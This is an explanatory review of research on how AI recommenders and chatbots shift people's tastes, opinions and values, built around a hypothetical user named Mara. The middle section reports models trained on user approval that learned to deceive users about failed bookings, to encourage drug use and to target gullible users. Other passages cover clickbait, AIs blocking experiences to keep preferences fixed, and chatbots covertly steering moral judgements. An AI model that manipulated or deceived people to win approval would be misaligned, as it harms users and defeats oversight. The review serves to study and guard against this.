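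Carroll and colleagues work through a similar case in a cooking game, where a robot helps a human player. The player can put onions in pots or carry finished soups to the counter, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. At first, they care only about carrying soups. A robot that serves those initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from picking up a single onion, even when the onion would improve the team's score, because the player might start to like the job. This is a thought experiment that nobody tested with players, but it shows how an AI could keep someone's preferences fixed by blocking an experience that might change them.

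The result also depends on who the person is when they enter the world. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing them to him and will win him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may go on encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking people again every year what they want would not reliably fix this, because a person whom the AI has kept the same will tend to give the same answer.

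An AI can also serve a person's past self by accident. In tests by Li and colleagues, language models failed to notice changed preferences, and tools for retrieval and memory did not make up for this. Designers could intend an AI to serve Mara's preferences as they change and still get one that serves the preferences she had last spring.

An objective that serves the entry self can even reward changing the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He hasn't pursued this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and no longer want to be one. By his entry ratings, the best policy is still to turn him into a poet and keep him one, although he would then rate each step of his life at −10.

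Derek arguably asked for this, since he said he would accept unhappiness, and people do choose vocations on those terms. But a human poet can change his mind and quit, while the AI would keep pushing Derek back to his desk. An AI that served Derek at each moment would instead leave him alone. An AI that served his final self would keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop, so that the ambitious Derek would return in time to approve of the poems.

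### Serving one privileged self

Designers could instead pick one point of view, θ_P, and have the AI judge every day by it. Personal extrapolated volition is one example, using the judgement of a Mara who knows more and has thought longer. This approach is appealing because the tired Mara, the newly arrived Mara and the Mara shaped by the world would all lose their special authority. Carroll and colleagues would not object if designers chose a self whose judgement led to good outcomes.

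Someone has to decide that energized Diana is a better judge than tired Diana and that Bob the believer is a worse judge than present Bob, because the mathematics can't settle either question. The AI also can't ask an extrapolated Mara for ratings, because no sequence of experiences will turn the actual Mara into someone who knows everything relevant and reasons without error. It would have to infer those ratings from the ratings and behaviour of ordinary Maras, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that, without further assumptions, you can't tell from behaviour which choices express preferences and which are mistakes.

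Correct ratings from the right judge wouldn't guarantee a happy occupant either. If the privileged Mara admired great composers and gave no weight to how the actual Mara felt, the AI could turn her into another Derek. A more sympathetic judge, which ideal-advisor theories try to supply, would count her misery against the plan. The formal model can express that judge's advice only indirectly, because its reward functions rate states and actions, not changes from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters because a person's view of how she would like to change may be exactly what an AI needs to know.

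*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that the model handles drifting preferences but ignores the idea that a person's values come in layers. A single θ holds everything from Mara's mood to her view of what makes a life worthwhile. When her rating of entertainment rises from 4 to 9, the model doesn't record whether she has merely got used to long evenings on the sofa or has stopped caring about music.

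### How far ahead the AI plans

Since changing Mara improves the AI's score only after seventeen days, designers might limit the AI to shorter plans. The most extreme limit is a myopic objective, which makes the AI maximize only today's rating. Under that objective, the AI would have Mara as she was on entry compose every day.

If the AI planned nine days ahead, it could not change her tastes within one plan. If it planned ten to sixteen days ahead, it could change them but would lose points by doing so. From seventeen days on, it would gain points. Shortening the planning horizon can therefore make an influence impossible or unrewarding, but it can also exclude losses that would have deterred the AI.

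The paper's example of a hidden harm is clickbait, since a misleading headline wins a click today but loses the reader's trust tomorrow. Suppose Mara rates an honest episode of her drama 6. If the AI falsely promises that tonight's episode will reveal everything, she enjoys the anticipation and rates the evening 8. The next day she feels cheated and rates whatever she sees 3, and then her trust recovers. An AI that plans one day at a time will trick her whenever she trusts it, and her ratings will average 5.5 a day. An AI that plans two days ahead will stay honest, because tricking her today yields 11 points over both days while honesty today yields at least 12. Her ratings will then average 6.

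Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also warn that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may be long enough for a recommender to be rewarded for forming addictive habits. No single horizon is safe against every kind of influence, and lengthening it can either encourage or discourage influence. In one of their constructed cases, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing him loses 10 points on each of two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, as if a novelty were wearing off. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

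It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender that chooses one video at a time may seem to have no plan, but it may be choosing the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. YouTube's system worked roughly like this in 2016. Each time operators retrain such a system on the results, its predictions take more account of how earlier choices affect later viewing. If the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. A personal world that chose each day separately, by its predicted effect on Mara's satisfaction over the next year, would likewise have a horizon of about a year.

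*Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimized for users' well-being, argues that today's training is too short-sighted. Developers ask people which of two responses is better within a single session, and this favours responses that agree and soothe over those that would help later. By contrast, *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) tests a recommender over ten turns with a simulated user, and its agent collects more total engagement than the systems it was compared against. The simulated user's responses depend on its history, so such a simulator could in principle let an agent learn how a recommendation affects the user's later reactions. The test involved no real users, and the simulator's developers describe it as a useful but imperfect proxy for human behaviour.

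### What models learned from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI systems act on these incentives in practice. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. In each round, the chat model held conversations, and the researchers trained it towards responses that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down. They then repeated this with the updated model.

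They set up four kinds of conversation in which users could approve of bad behaviour. Some users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs or violence and rewarded it for supporting them, so the model learned to encourage them. In the booking conversations, the reservation tool failed, but users could not see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of the trip. It also learned to agree with even the most extreme opinions of users who asked political questions.

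The remaining setting comes closest to Mara's ten days of entertainment. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It raised its later ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In the other three settings, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had.

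Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It targeted these users even when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

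That result is the most relevant to personal worlds. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general, whereas a user reveals things about herself that let the model learn tricks that work on her. An AI that has run Mara's world for years would know her better than any chatbot knows its users, and no feedback from less susceptible people would offset hers.

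The safeguards helped only partly. Mixing in standard safety training, even as three quarters of the data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

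These experiments used conversations of only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly, so the experiments provide no evidence about influence over months. They also involved no real users, but Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which models learned to mislead real people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions.

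A later paper, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), also uses the therapy setting with simulated users. It reports that safety training can increase or reduce the harmful behaviour that emerges, depending on how the environment is designed.

Evidence from products with real users supports the same conclusion, though the harms are milder. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models built to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue a conversation. At first the predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality. But users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, so training directly on the predictions rewarded flattery. After a failed experiment, the developers used the predictions only as an extra score when ranking candidate responses. Han and colleagues (2025) trained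 a system on users' positive reactions, which improved results in live use but also created pressure to game the signal, according to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026). That paper instead proposes predicting several specific behaviours over different periods, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalize it.

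These findings make it likely that a model trained on approval will get approval in ways its developers didn't intend. None of the studies measured whether users' values changed.

### Would a well-aligned AI do this?

The chatbots in the experiments are badly aligned, since nobody wants a therapist to recommend drugs. The formal cases are harder to dismiss as bad alignment, because the AI's only objective there is to get high ratings from the person, and it knows how every possible Mara would rate every possible day. It still has to favour some of those Maras over others, and the word "aligned" doesn't specify which.

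One could define a well-aligned AI as one that strikes the right balance between them. Carroll and colleagues show that this definition is coherent, because if the right balance can be written as a score for a person's whole history, an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward can represent it. An AI could therefore follow the right rule if someone could state it. But the proof works for any rule, good or bad, so it doesn't help us find the right one.

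The reply is stronger if it concerns the means an AI may use. A rule against deception would protect Bob from false theories and users from imaginary bookings. It would do less for Mara, because ten evenings of comedy she enjoys involve no lie, threat or tampering with her brain.

The reply can also appeal to judgement. People usually help friends whose preferences change in ways that are acceptable, without a theory of which self to serve, and Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could learn to do the same. Bob and Diana look identical only because the model omits the facts most people would mention first, that one of them comes to believe falsehoods and the other gets some exercise. An AI that considered such facts could treat the two differently. The mathematical result rules out a general formula that ignores those facts, but it is compatible with good judgement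 about particular cases.

Relying on judgement requires someone to check it, and the AI's own explanations may not be enough. When Williams and colleagues had a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But if training rewards an AI for keeping Mara on the sofa, it may also learn to give long, sincere explanations of why staying there is good for her.

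## How repeated exposure moves tastes and opinions

An AI can change Mara's preferences even if it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose it offers her whatever she likes best at the moment and never plans beyond tonight. If people like their favourites more each time they encounter them, her preferences will still drift. Mathematical models describe how this could happen, and experiments on real platforms test parts of it, mostly by measuring political opinions over a few weeks.

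### A rule for how liking grows

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models how recommended items change a person's tastes, using a rule from earlier research on how opinions polarize. The model describes her tastes as a list of numbers, one for each attribute an item can have, such as a genre or a theme, and describes each item with a second list covering the same attributes. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives her affinity for the item, which represents the rating she would give it. After each item, her tastes move towards it if she likes it and away from it if she dislikes it, and they move further when her reaction is stronger.

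If *m* is Mara's list, *x* is the item's list and *m*·*x* is her affinity for the item, then

new *m* = *m* + η(*m*·*x*)*x*, rescaled to length 1

The number η (eta) sets how impressionable she is. Rescaling to length 1 means the squares of her numbers always add up to 1.

Suppose Mara starts at 0.8 for composing and 0.6 for entertainment, and η is 0.5. The AI can offer an evening of pure composing or one of pure entertainment, and it always picks the better match. On the first evening it picks composing, which has an affinity of 0.8. The rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her number for composing, giving 1.2, and leaves entertainment at 0.6. The new list has length √(1.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.34, so rescaling it to length 1 gives 0.89 for composing and 0.45 for entertainment. Composing is now further ahead, and the AI picks it again.

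| Evenings so far | Composing | Entertainment | Entertainment relative to composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% |

Each evening divides the last column by 1 + η, so a less impressionable Mara changes in the same way but more slowly. With η at 0.01, entertainment takes 203 evenings instead of five to fall below a tenth of composing. Dean and Morgenstern also consider people who become less impressionable over time. The neglected taste still fades to nothing, though more slowly.

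Here, an AI that plans only for tonight turns her into someone who only wants to compose, whereas in the earlier case the AI gained by turning her into someone who loved entertainment. She arrived wanting both, and nobody decided that she should lose her interest in entertainment, even if that may sound better than losing her interest in composing.

Part of the fading comes from the rescaling. Before that step, Mara's number for entertainment is still 0.6, so in the model composing doesn't itself make comedies less funny to her. The rescaling keeps the total of her tastes fixed, so one can grow only if others shrink. This is reasonable for evenings, since she has only one each day, but less so for enjoyment, since people can come to love a second thing without loving the first any less.

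The AI's usual target, maximizing affinity, also constrains it very little in this model. If the AI offered Mara only entertainment from the start, her affinity for entertainment would rise from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.93 over the first three evenings and then approach 1. Compared with a perfect score of 1 every evening, the AI would lose about 0.9 points in total, however long she stayed. If it offered only composing, it would lose about 0.4. Making Mara a spectator rather than a composer would therefore lower the AI's lifetime total by only about half a point. Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeating any one item a person likes at all loses only a limited total, so they call maximizing affinity almost trivial.

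Mara's tastes shift because she spends more evenings on one activity than the other. If the AI strictly alternated composing and entertainment, their effects would cancel and her tastes would return to 0.8 and 0.6 every second night. Dividing her time in proportion to her tastes, with four evenings of composing for every three of entertainment, would still shift them, because each week would have one extra evening of composing. Her taste for entertainment would fade as before. Dean and Morgenstern show that a suitable random mix can keep someone's preferences near their starting point, if the available items are varied enough and the person becomes less impressionable over time. An AI that did this for Mara would again be serving her entry self, with the same risk of entrenchment.

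The rule leaves out boredom, which has the opposite effect. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of recommendations that are too alike. If a fifth evening at the piano made Mara want a comedy, an AI that followed her momentary wishes would preserve both tastes without aiming to.

### When interests run to extremes

In Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, boredom and reinforcement are two settings of the same equation. Mara has a level of interest in each item, positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't, and the level can change every time the item appears. In the simplest version,

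next interest = (1 + *k*) × current interest + *b*

If *k* is 0.1 and *b* is 0, an interest of 1 grows to 1.1, then 1.21, and passes 100 within fifty exposures. If *k* is −0.5 and *b* is 1, an interest of 1 moves to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and settles at 2. For any *k* between −2 and 0, repeated exposure brings interest to a stable level. If *k* is positive, interest rises or falls without limit unless it starts exactly at the level that exposure leaves unchanged. If *k* is below −2, interest swings more and more widely.

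Real reactions are partly random, so Jiang and colleagues also give conditions for interests that move by chance. They distinguish two outcomes. In weak degeneracy, interest eventually strays further from its starting point than any limit one cares to name, but it may come back in between. In strong degeneracy, it leaves and never returns. Weak degeneracy follows, apart from a technical requirement, if:

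- the item keeps reappearing without end; and
- there is some level of interest above which a further rise always remains possible, and below which a further fall always remains possible.

Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition:

- no single exposure changes interest by more than a fixed amount; and
- once interest is high enough, it rises on average by at least some minimum each time, and once it is low enough, it falls on average by at least some minimum.

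Jiang and colleagues call these conditions mild, which is fair for the weak version. But the weak version has little bearing on a human lifetime. Someone whose interest nearly always returned to its usual level could satisfy it, because random ups and downs that continue forever will eventually include a huge one. The strong version describes the runaway that people worry about, but it requires intense interests to keep intensifying, so a love of comic dramas that levelled off would not qualify.

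When the object of a runaway interest keeps reappearing, the AI affects only how fast the interest changes. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user with self-reinforcing interests who saw five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 rounds. Four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed both their recommendations and her strongest interests to five items. The fifth, which chose at random, also moved her interests, but much more slowly. A recommender given her exact current interests moved them faster than two that had to estimate them from her clicks. Adding a little random error to that information made the change faster still, because the errors turned up items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger errors slowed it down.

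The researchers built the runaway into their simulated user, so the simulation can't show that real people have such interests. It does suggest that better measurement wouldn't protect people who do. An AI that could read Mara's satisfaction perfectly would resemble the recommender with perfect knowledge.

The most effective remedy was a growing supply of new items, so that no item had to be recommended forever. When the pool grew in proportion to time, both recommenders that learned from clicks stopped the runaway, but the two with perfect knowledge didn't, because they kept recommending the favourites. A personal world could invent new things without end, but an "item" in this analysis can also be a whole category, so someone who watches a new comic drama every evening may still be getting the same item each time.

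### Mistaken about one's own tastes

Exposure may change what Mara believes about her tastes without changing the tastes themselves. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer whose true preferences never change but who has to discover them by experience. Each experience is a bundle of goods or attributes. The consumer's enjoyment of it is the sum of what each part is truly worth to her, plus random noise. She estimates the worth of each part by finding the values that best fit all her experiences so far.

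Mara's estimates improve only if her experiences vary in a way that lets her judge their parts separately. Suppose her world always pairs a comic drama with dinner among friends, and she rates her enjoyment of these evenings at about 10. The drama may contribute 8 and the dinner 2, or the other way round. Repeating the same evening a thousand times would not help her work out which, but having dinner once without the drama would.

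A provider who knew both an occupant's true tastes and her mistakes about them could stop her learning while she went on consuming. Suppose she overrates drama by 2 and underrates the cello by 2. An evening with equal amounts of both is, on average, as enjoyable as she expected, so she corrects neither mistake. Even a provider who doesn't know her tastes can slow her learning by repeating combinations that already dominate her past, or speed it up by offering their elements separately.

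Mara gets no direct evidence about things she never encounters, so she could live for decades near an instrument she would have loved and never find out. Della Lena and colleagues point out that even a large amount of experience can teach a person very little.

Someone watching only Mara's choices could confuse this with the drift in Dean and Morgenstern's model, since in both cases she keeps composing and never asks for a cello. Giving her one would help tell the two apart. A few good lessons could correct her if she had merely misjudged her tastes, but if her tastes had changed, she might try the cello and correctly conclude that she dislikes it. Both probably happen in real people, and neither model includes data on how much each contributes.

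### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest field evidence here that a recommender can move opinions comes from an experiment on X that Gauthier and colleagues ran between July and September 2023 without the company's involvement. At the time, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

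Before the study, about three quarters of the participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. One measured the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the other measured the effect of turning it off among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed.

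Switching from a chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change. This null result came from the larger group, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain it.

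The accounts people follow may explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organizations, and it favoured conservative content. Some users who saw conservative activists' posts this way began to follow them. Gauthier and colleagues found that participants who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in a chronological feed than those who had never left that feed. Returning to a chronological feed would not have undone this, because it shows posts from the accounts a user follows, and the algorithm had influenced which accounts those were.

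Something similar could happen to Mara. After ten years, her friends, her habits and the instruments she can play would partly result from what the AI had offered her. She would still have them if the AI stopped tailoring her world, so a later "neutral" period would not return her to the baseline, the life she would have had without the system.

The explanation has a gap, though. The study compared newcomers to the algorithm with long-standing users who left it, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. These two groups had chosen different feeds in the first place. The asymmetry remained after adjustment for age, education and other recorded traits, but people who go out of their way to pick a chronological feed may differ in unrecorded ways, such as a desire for control. The shift in opinion also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats'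 views hardly changed.

### Null results on Meta's platforms and on a copy of YouTube

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no such effect. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). People saw a different selection of political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. Related studies of Meta's platforms found that like-minded content was common but had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

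These results agree with the half of the X experiment that also switched an algorithm off. They would look the same whether Meta's algorithms had already changed users' opinions in a lasting way or had never changed them. Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether give some support to the first explanation. Deactivating accounts in 2018 reduced political polarization, and deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the algorithm. But it also removes everything else on the platform, so these experiments can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

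The null results on YouTube-style recommendations need a different explanation, because the researchers added slant instead of removing it. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video for some participants, and three did for others. Participants answered questions about the policy a week before watching and again immediately after.

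The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They raised the share of liberal videos by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Attitudes hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were small shifts in one study, of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. The fourth experiment assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme, which didn't substantially shift attitudes either.

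This is good evidence that a single YouTube session doesn't radicalize people in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about tailoring in general, because the main comparison was between feeds with two like-minded recommendations out of four and feeds with three. Moderates' attitudes did depend on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, so the videos could persuade, but changing one recommendation in four made little difference to the session. People watched for 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say their design can't address exposure over months or years.

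### When the recommender changes instead of the person

A person's behaviour can also shift for a long time because of something the recommender system has learned. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities gently told viewers to go to sleep. It ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 in the morning for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each user had been shown one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

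The campaign backfired, raising late-night use in the treated group by 14.75% that week and total use by 2.18%, although only 18% of the group received a reminder. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The effect on total use stayed at about 1% for six weeks but had disappeared by week eight.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities. Because it rarely showed them celebrity videos, it had little data to correct the estimate. The reminders put celebrity content in front of these users, they responded, and the algorithm updated its estimate. The feeds support this account. In the following eight weeks, treated users' feeds contained a larger share of videos about games, anime and sports, which people who like celebrity content also tend to watch, and a smaller share about books and current affairs. Relative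 to their usual shares, games rose by 3.9% and books fell by 2.4%.

The share of celebrity entertainment itself rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games, which fits this explanation less well. The changed feeds also don't rule out that weeks of different videos changed people's tastes. But a change in the system's model of a user is enough to keep that user's behaviour different long after an intervention ends.

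This makes even kind interruptions risky in a personal world. Suppose Mara's AI sends a charming neighbour to suggest that she go to bed, and she keeps him talking until three in the morning. The AI may infer that she likes charming neighbours. Her evenings would then change for weeks, and an outside observer might conclude that she had become more sociable when only the AI's estimate of her had changed.

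### From weeks of feeds to years in a world

The shift on X was 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. If every further seven weeks added as much, the shift would reach 0.9 after one year and about 9 after ten, putting the average user further out than practically anyone in the original population. Growth like that can't continue. If each further seven weeks added half as much as the last, the total would never exceed 0.24. The experiment establishes that a feed can move opinions, but seven weeks is too short to tell whether the shift would keep growing steadily for a while, level off, or fade once the news moves on.

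The experiments also varied only one of many influences on participants. Someone who saw more posts by activists still had colleagues, relatives and other news that could counter the effect. Mara's AI would arrange her colleagues and news too, which is a reason to expect larger effects in a personal world. But the size of a feed's effect can't simply be scaled up. X's algorithm moved people to the right because it favoured conservative posts in a heated political year. A world without politics might leave Mara's political opinions unchanged, or weaken them because she no longer used them, and a feed experiment wouldn't predict either outcome.

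Most of the outcomes were opinions, but Mara's story has so far been mainly about tastes, for which there is less evidence. Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, played ten-second song excerpts to 30 people who had already said which of the songs they liked. Before each excerpt, a recommender predicted whether the listener would like it. A prediction of dislike lowered ratings of songs people liked by 0.78 points on a nine-point scale, and a prediction of liking raised ratings of songs they disliked by 0.55. Predictions of dislike lowered ratings more when they came from a recommender that was usually right. An AI that has predicted Mara's tastes correctly for years might therefore sway her by telling her what she will enjoy. But the listeners rated each song right after hearing a few seconds of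 it, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

The experiments did not measure values. The closest outcomes in the X study were partisanship and hostility towards the other party, and neither changed. These attitudes are more settled than a view about one investigation, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest they may be too rigid to shift in a short time. However, another experiment that re-ranked posts on X did affect hostility between parties. Party loyalty is also a poor measure of someone's values, since a person can change parties because she cares as much about fairness as ever, or stay in her party after she stops caring about fairness.

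A change in tastes may eventually change a value. If Mara stops composing, she loses skill, then the friends who played with her, and perhaps in the end her belief that making music is worth the trouble. Or she may keep that belief and return to the piano at sixty because of it. In Dean and Morgenstern's terms, her values may have a much smaller η than her tastes, or they may follow a different rule. A feed experiment that ends after seven weeks would record no change in either case.

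## How conversation with AI systems moves values

The AI running a personal world would also talk to its occupant. It would speak through Mara's piano teacher, her neighbours and any guide she consulted, and she might spend hours a day with them. Some experiments with chatbots have measured values, which the feed experiments did not.

### Influence without persuasion

Suppose a friend asks Mara to help him move house on the weekend when she planned to finish a song. She asks her piano teacher what she should think about. The teacher recommends nothing and says only true things, but she can still influence Mara in four ways:

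- She chooses which considerations to raise. She might mention how close the song is to being finished, but not that the friend once looked after Mara through an illness.
- She chooses how much attention each one gets. Three questions about the song and one about the friend make the song seem the weightier matter.
- She can agree with Mara. If Mara grumbles that people ask too much of her, the teacher can sympathise and leave it there.
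- She supplies words. If she calls the weekend "protected time" and Mara adopts the phrase, a request for help starts to sound like an intrusion.

Training that rewards approval could teach an AI to do these things. The AI could also do them without that incentive, because every conversation has to leave something out.

### Schwartz's circle of values

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether ordinary chatbots shift people's values while trying to stay neutral. They measured values with a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as broad goals that people rank against one another. His refined theory places 19 values around a circle. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours, while values on opposite sides compete. Most of them fall into four groups:

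- openness to change, such as independence, novelty and pleasure;
- self-enhancement, such as achievement and power;
- conservation, such as security, tradition and conformity;
- self-transcendence, such as care for other people and for nature.

Openness to change and self-enhancement together make up personal focus. Conservation and self-transcendence make up social focus.

The questionnaire contains 57 short portraits of people, three for each value. Respondents rate how much each person resembles them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers subtract each respondent's average rating to see which values matter more to that respondent than others. Rahman and colleagues divided the portraits into three forms of 19, so that they could measure people three times without repeating a portrait. Their main score was

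personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement)/7 − (conservation + self-transcendence)/2

Each term is the average rating for that group, and 4 and 3 are the numbers of portraits in the two personal groups. If Mara's averages are 5 for openness, 3 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence, her score is 4.14 − 4.5 = −0.36, slightly on the social side. If she then rated each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher, her score would rise by 3/7, or 0.43, to 0.07, and she would give the two sides almost equal weight.

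### Ten minutes with a neutral chatbot

The preregistered experiment involved 200 US adults and had three rounds. In each round, participants read a real request for advice, wrote their own advice, and filled in one version of the questionnaire. Every request set personal interests against social ones. In one, the writer had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in the city that he and his partner preferred.

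Nobody used AI in the first or third round. In the second, 150 people discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the request. The chatbots were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything, and their instructions named no values.

Right after the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more among ChatGPT users than in the fixed-text group, 0.38 points more among Claude users and 0.31 points more among Gemini users. These are effects of *d* = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 (the difference divided by the standard deviation of starting scores), about as large as those in earlier experiments that deliberately targeted particular values. Most of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement, the weight participants gave to achievement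 and status. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence, which reflect concern for others, hardly fell.

By the end of the third round, which took about six minutes, the differences from the fixed-text group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, none of them statistically significant. The chatbot users' scores had fallen by 0.20 to 0.27, while the fixed-text group's had risen by 0.11. About a third of the narrowing came from the fixed-text group's rise, which may have happened because answering questions about values three times in a row itself affects scores.

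People's values shifted the same way, but their priorities didn't become detectably more alike. Rahman and colleagues separated the direction of a person's value profile, meaning which values come first, from its magnitude, meaning how far ahead they come. Two people may both put independence above tradition, one by a wide margin and the other narrowly. The researchers detected no convergence in direction, though a study of this size could miss a modest one. Magnitudes did become more alike by the third round, when their spread had shrunk by 39% of its starting level relative to the fixed-text group. This difference arose partly because overall spread grew in the fixed-text group, whose members had no conversation, while it shrank among chatbot users.

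Participants also picked up their chatbot's language. Their advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's about the same request with the same model. They rarely copied whole phrases, and their advice did not become more like other participants' advice. Neither how much they borrowed nor how much they liked or trusted the chatbot explained how far their values moved. If the same is true of Mara, she could learn little about her piano teacher's influence on her from her opinion of the teacher.

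Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy populations, which put relatively more weight on personal interests. They base this on earlier studies of what chatbots write. The experiment doesn't establish which part of the conversations had the effect. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so some of the shift may come from participants thinking longer about the dilemma.

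### When the chatbot has a direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot with an assigned goal. After rating the other four, they chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

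Without telling participants, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. It was instructed to do this mainly by choosing what to emphasise. It asked about foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role to make an act seem worse, and about motives, pressure and whether the damage could be repaired to make it seem more excusable. Mara's teacher could use the same methods.

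Ratings that the chatbot tried to lower fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat and were at 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 people had given ratings low enough to be included. Average ratings of the undiscussed acts barely changed. Participants found the two kinds of chat equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence.

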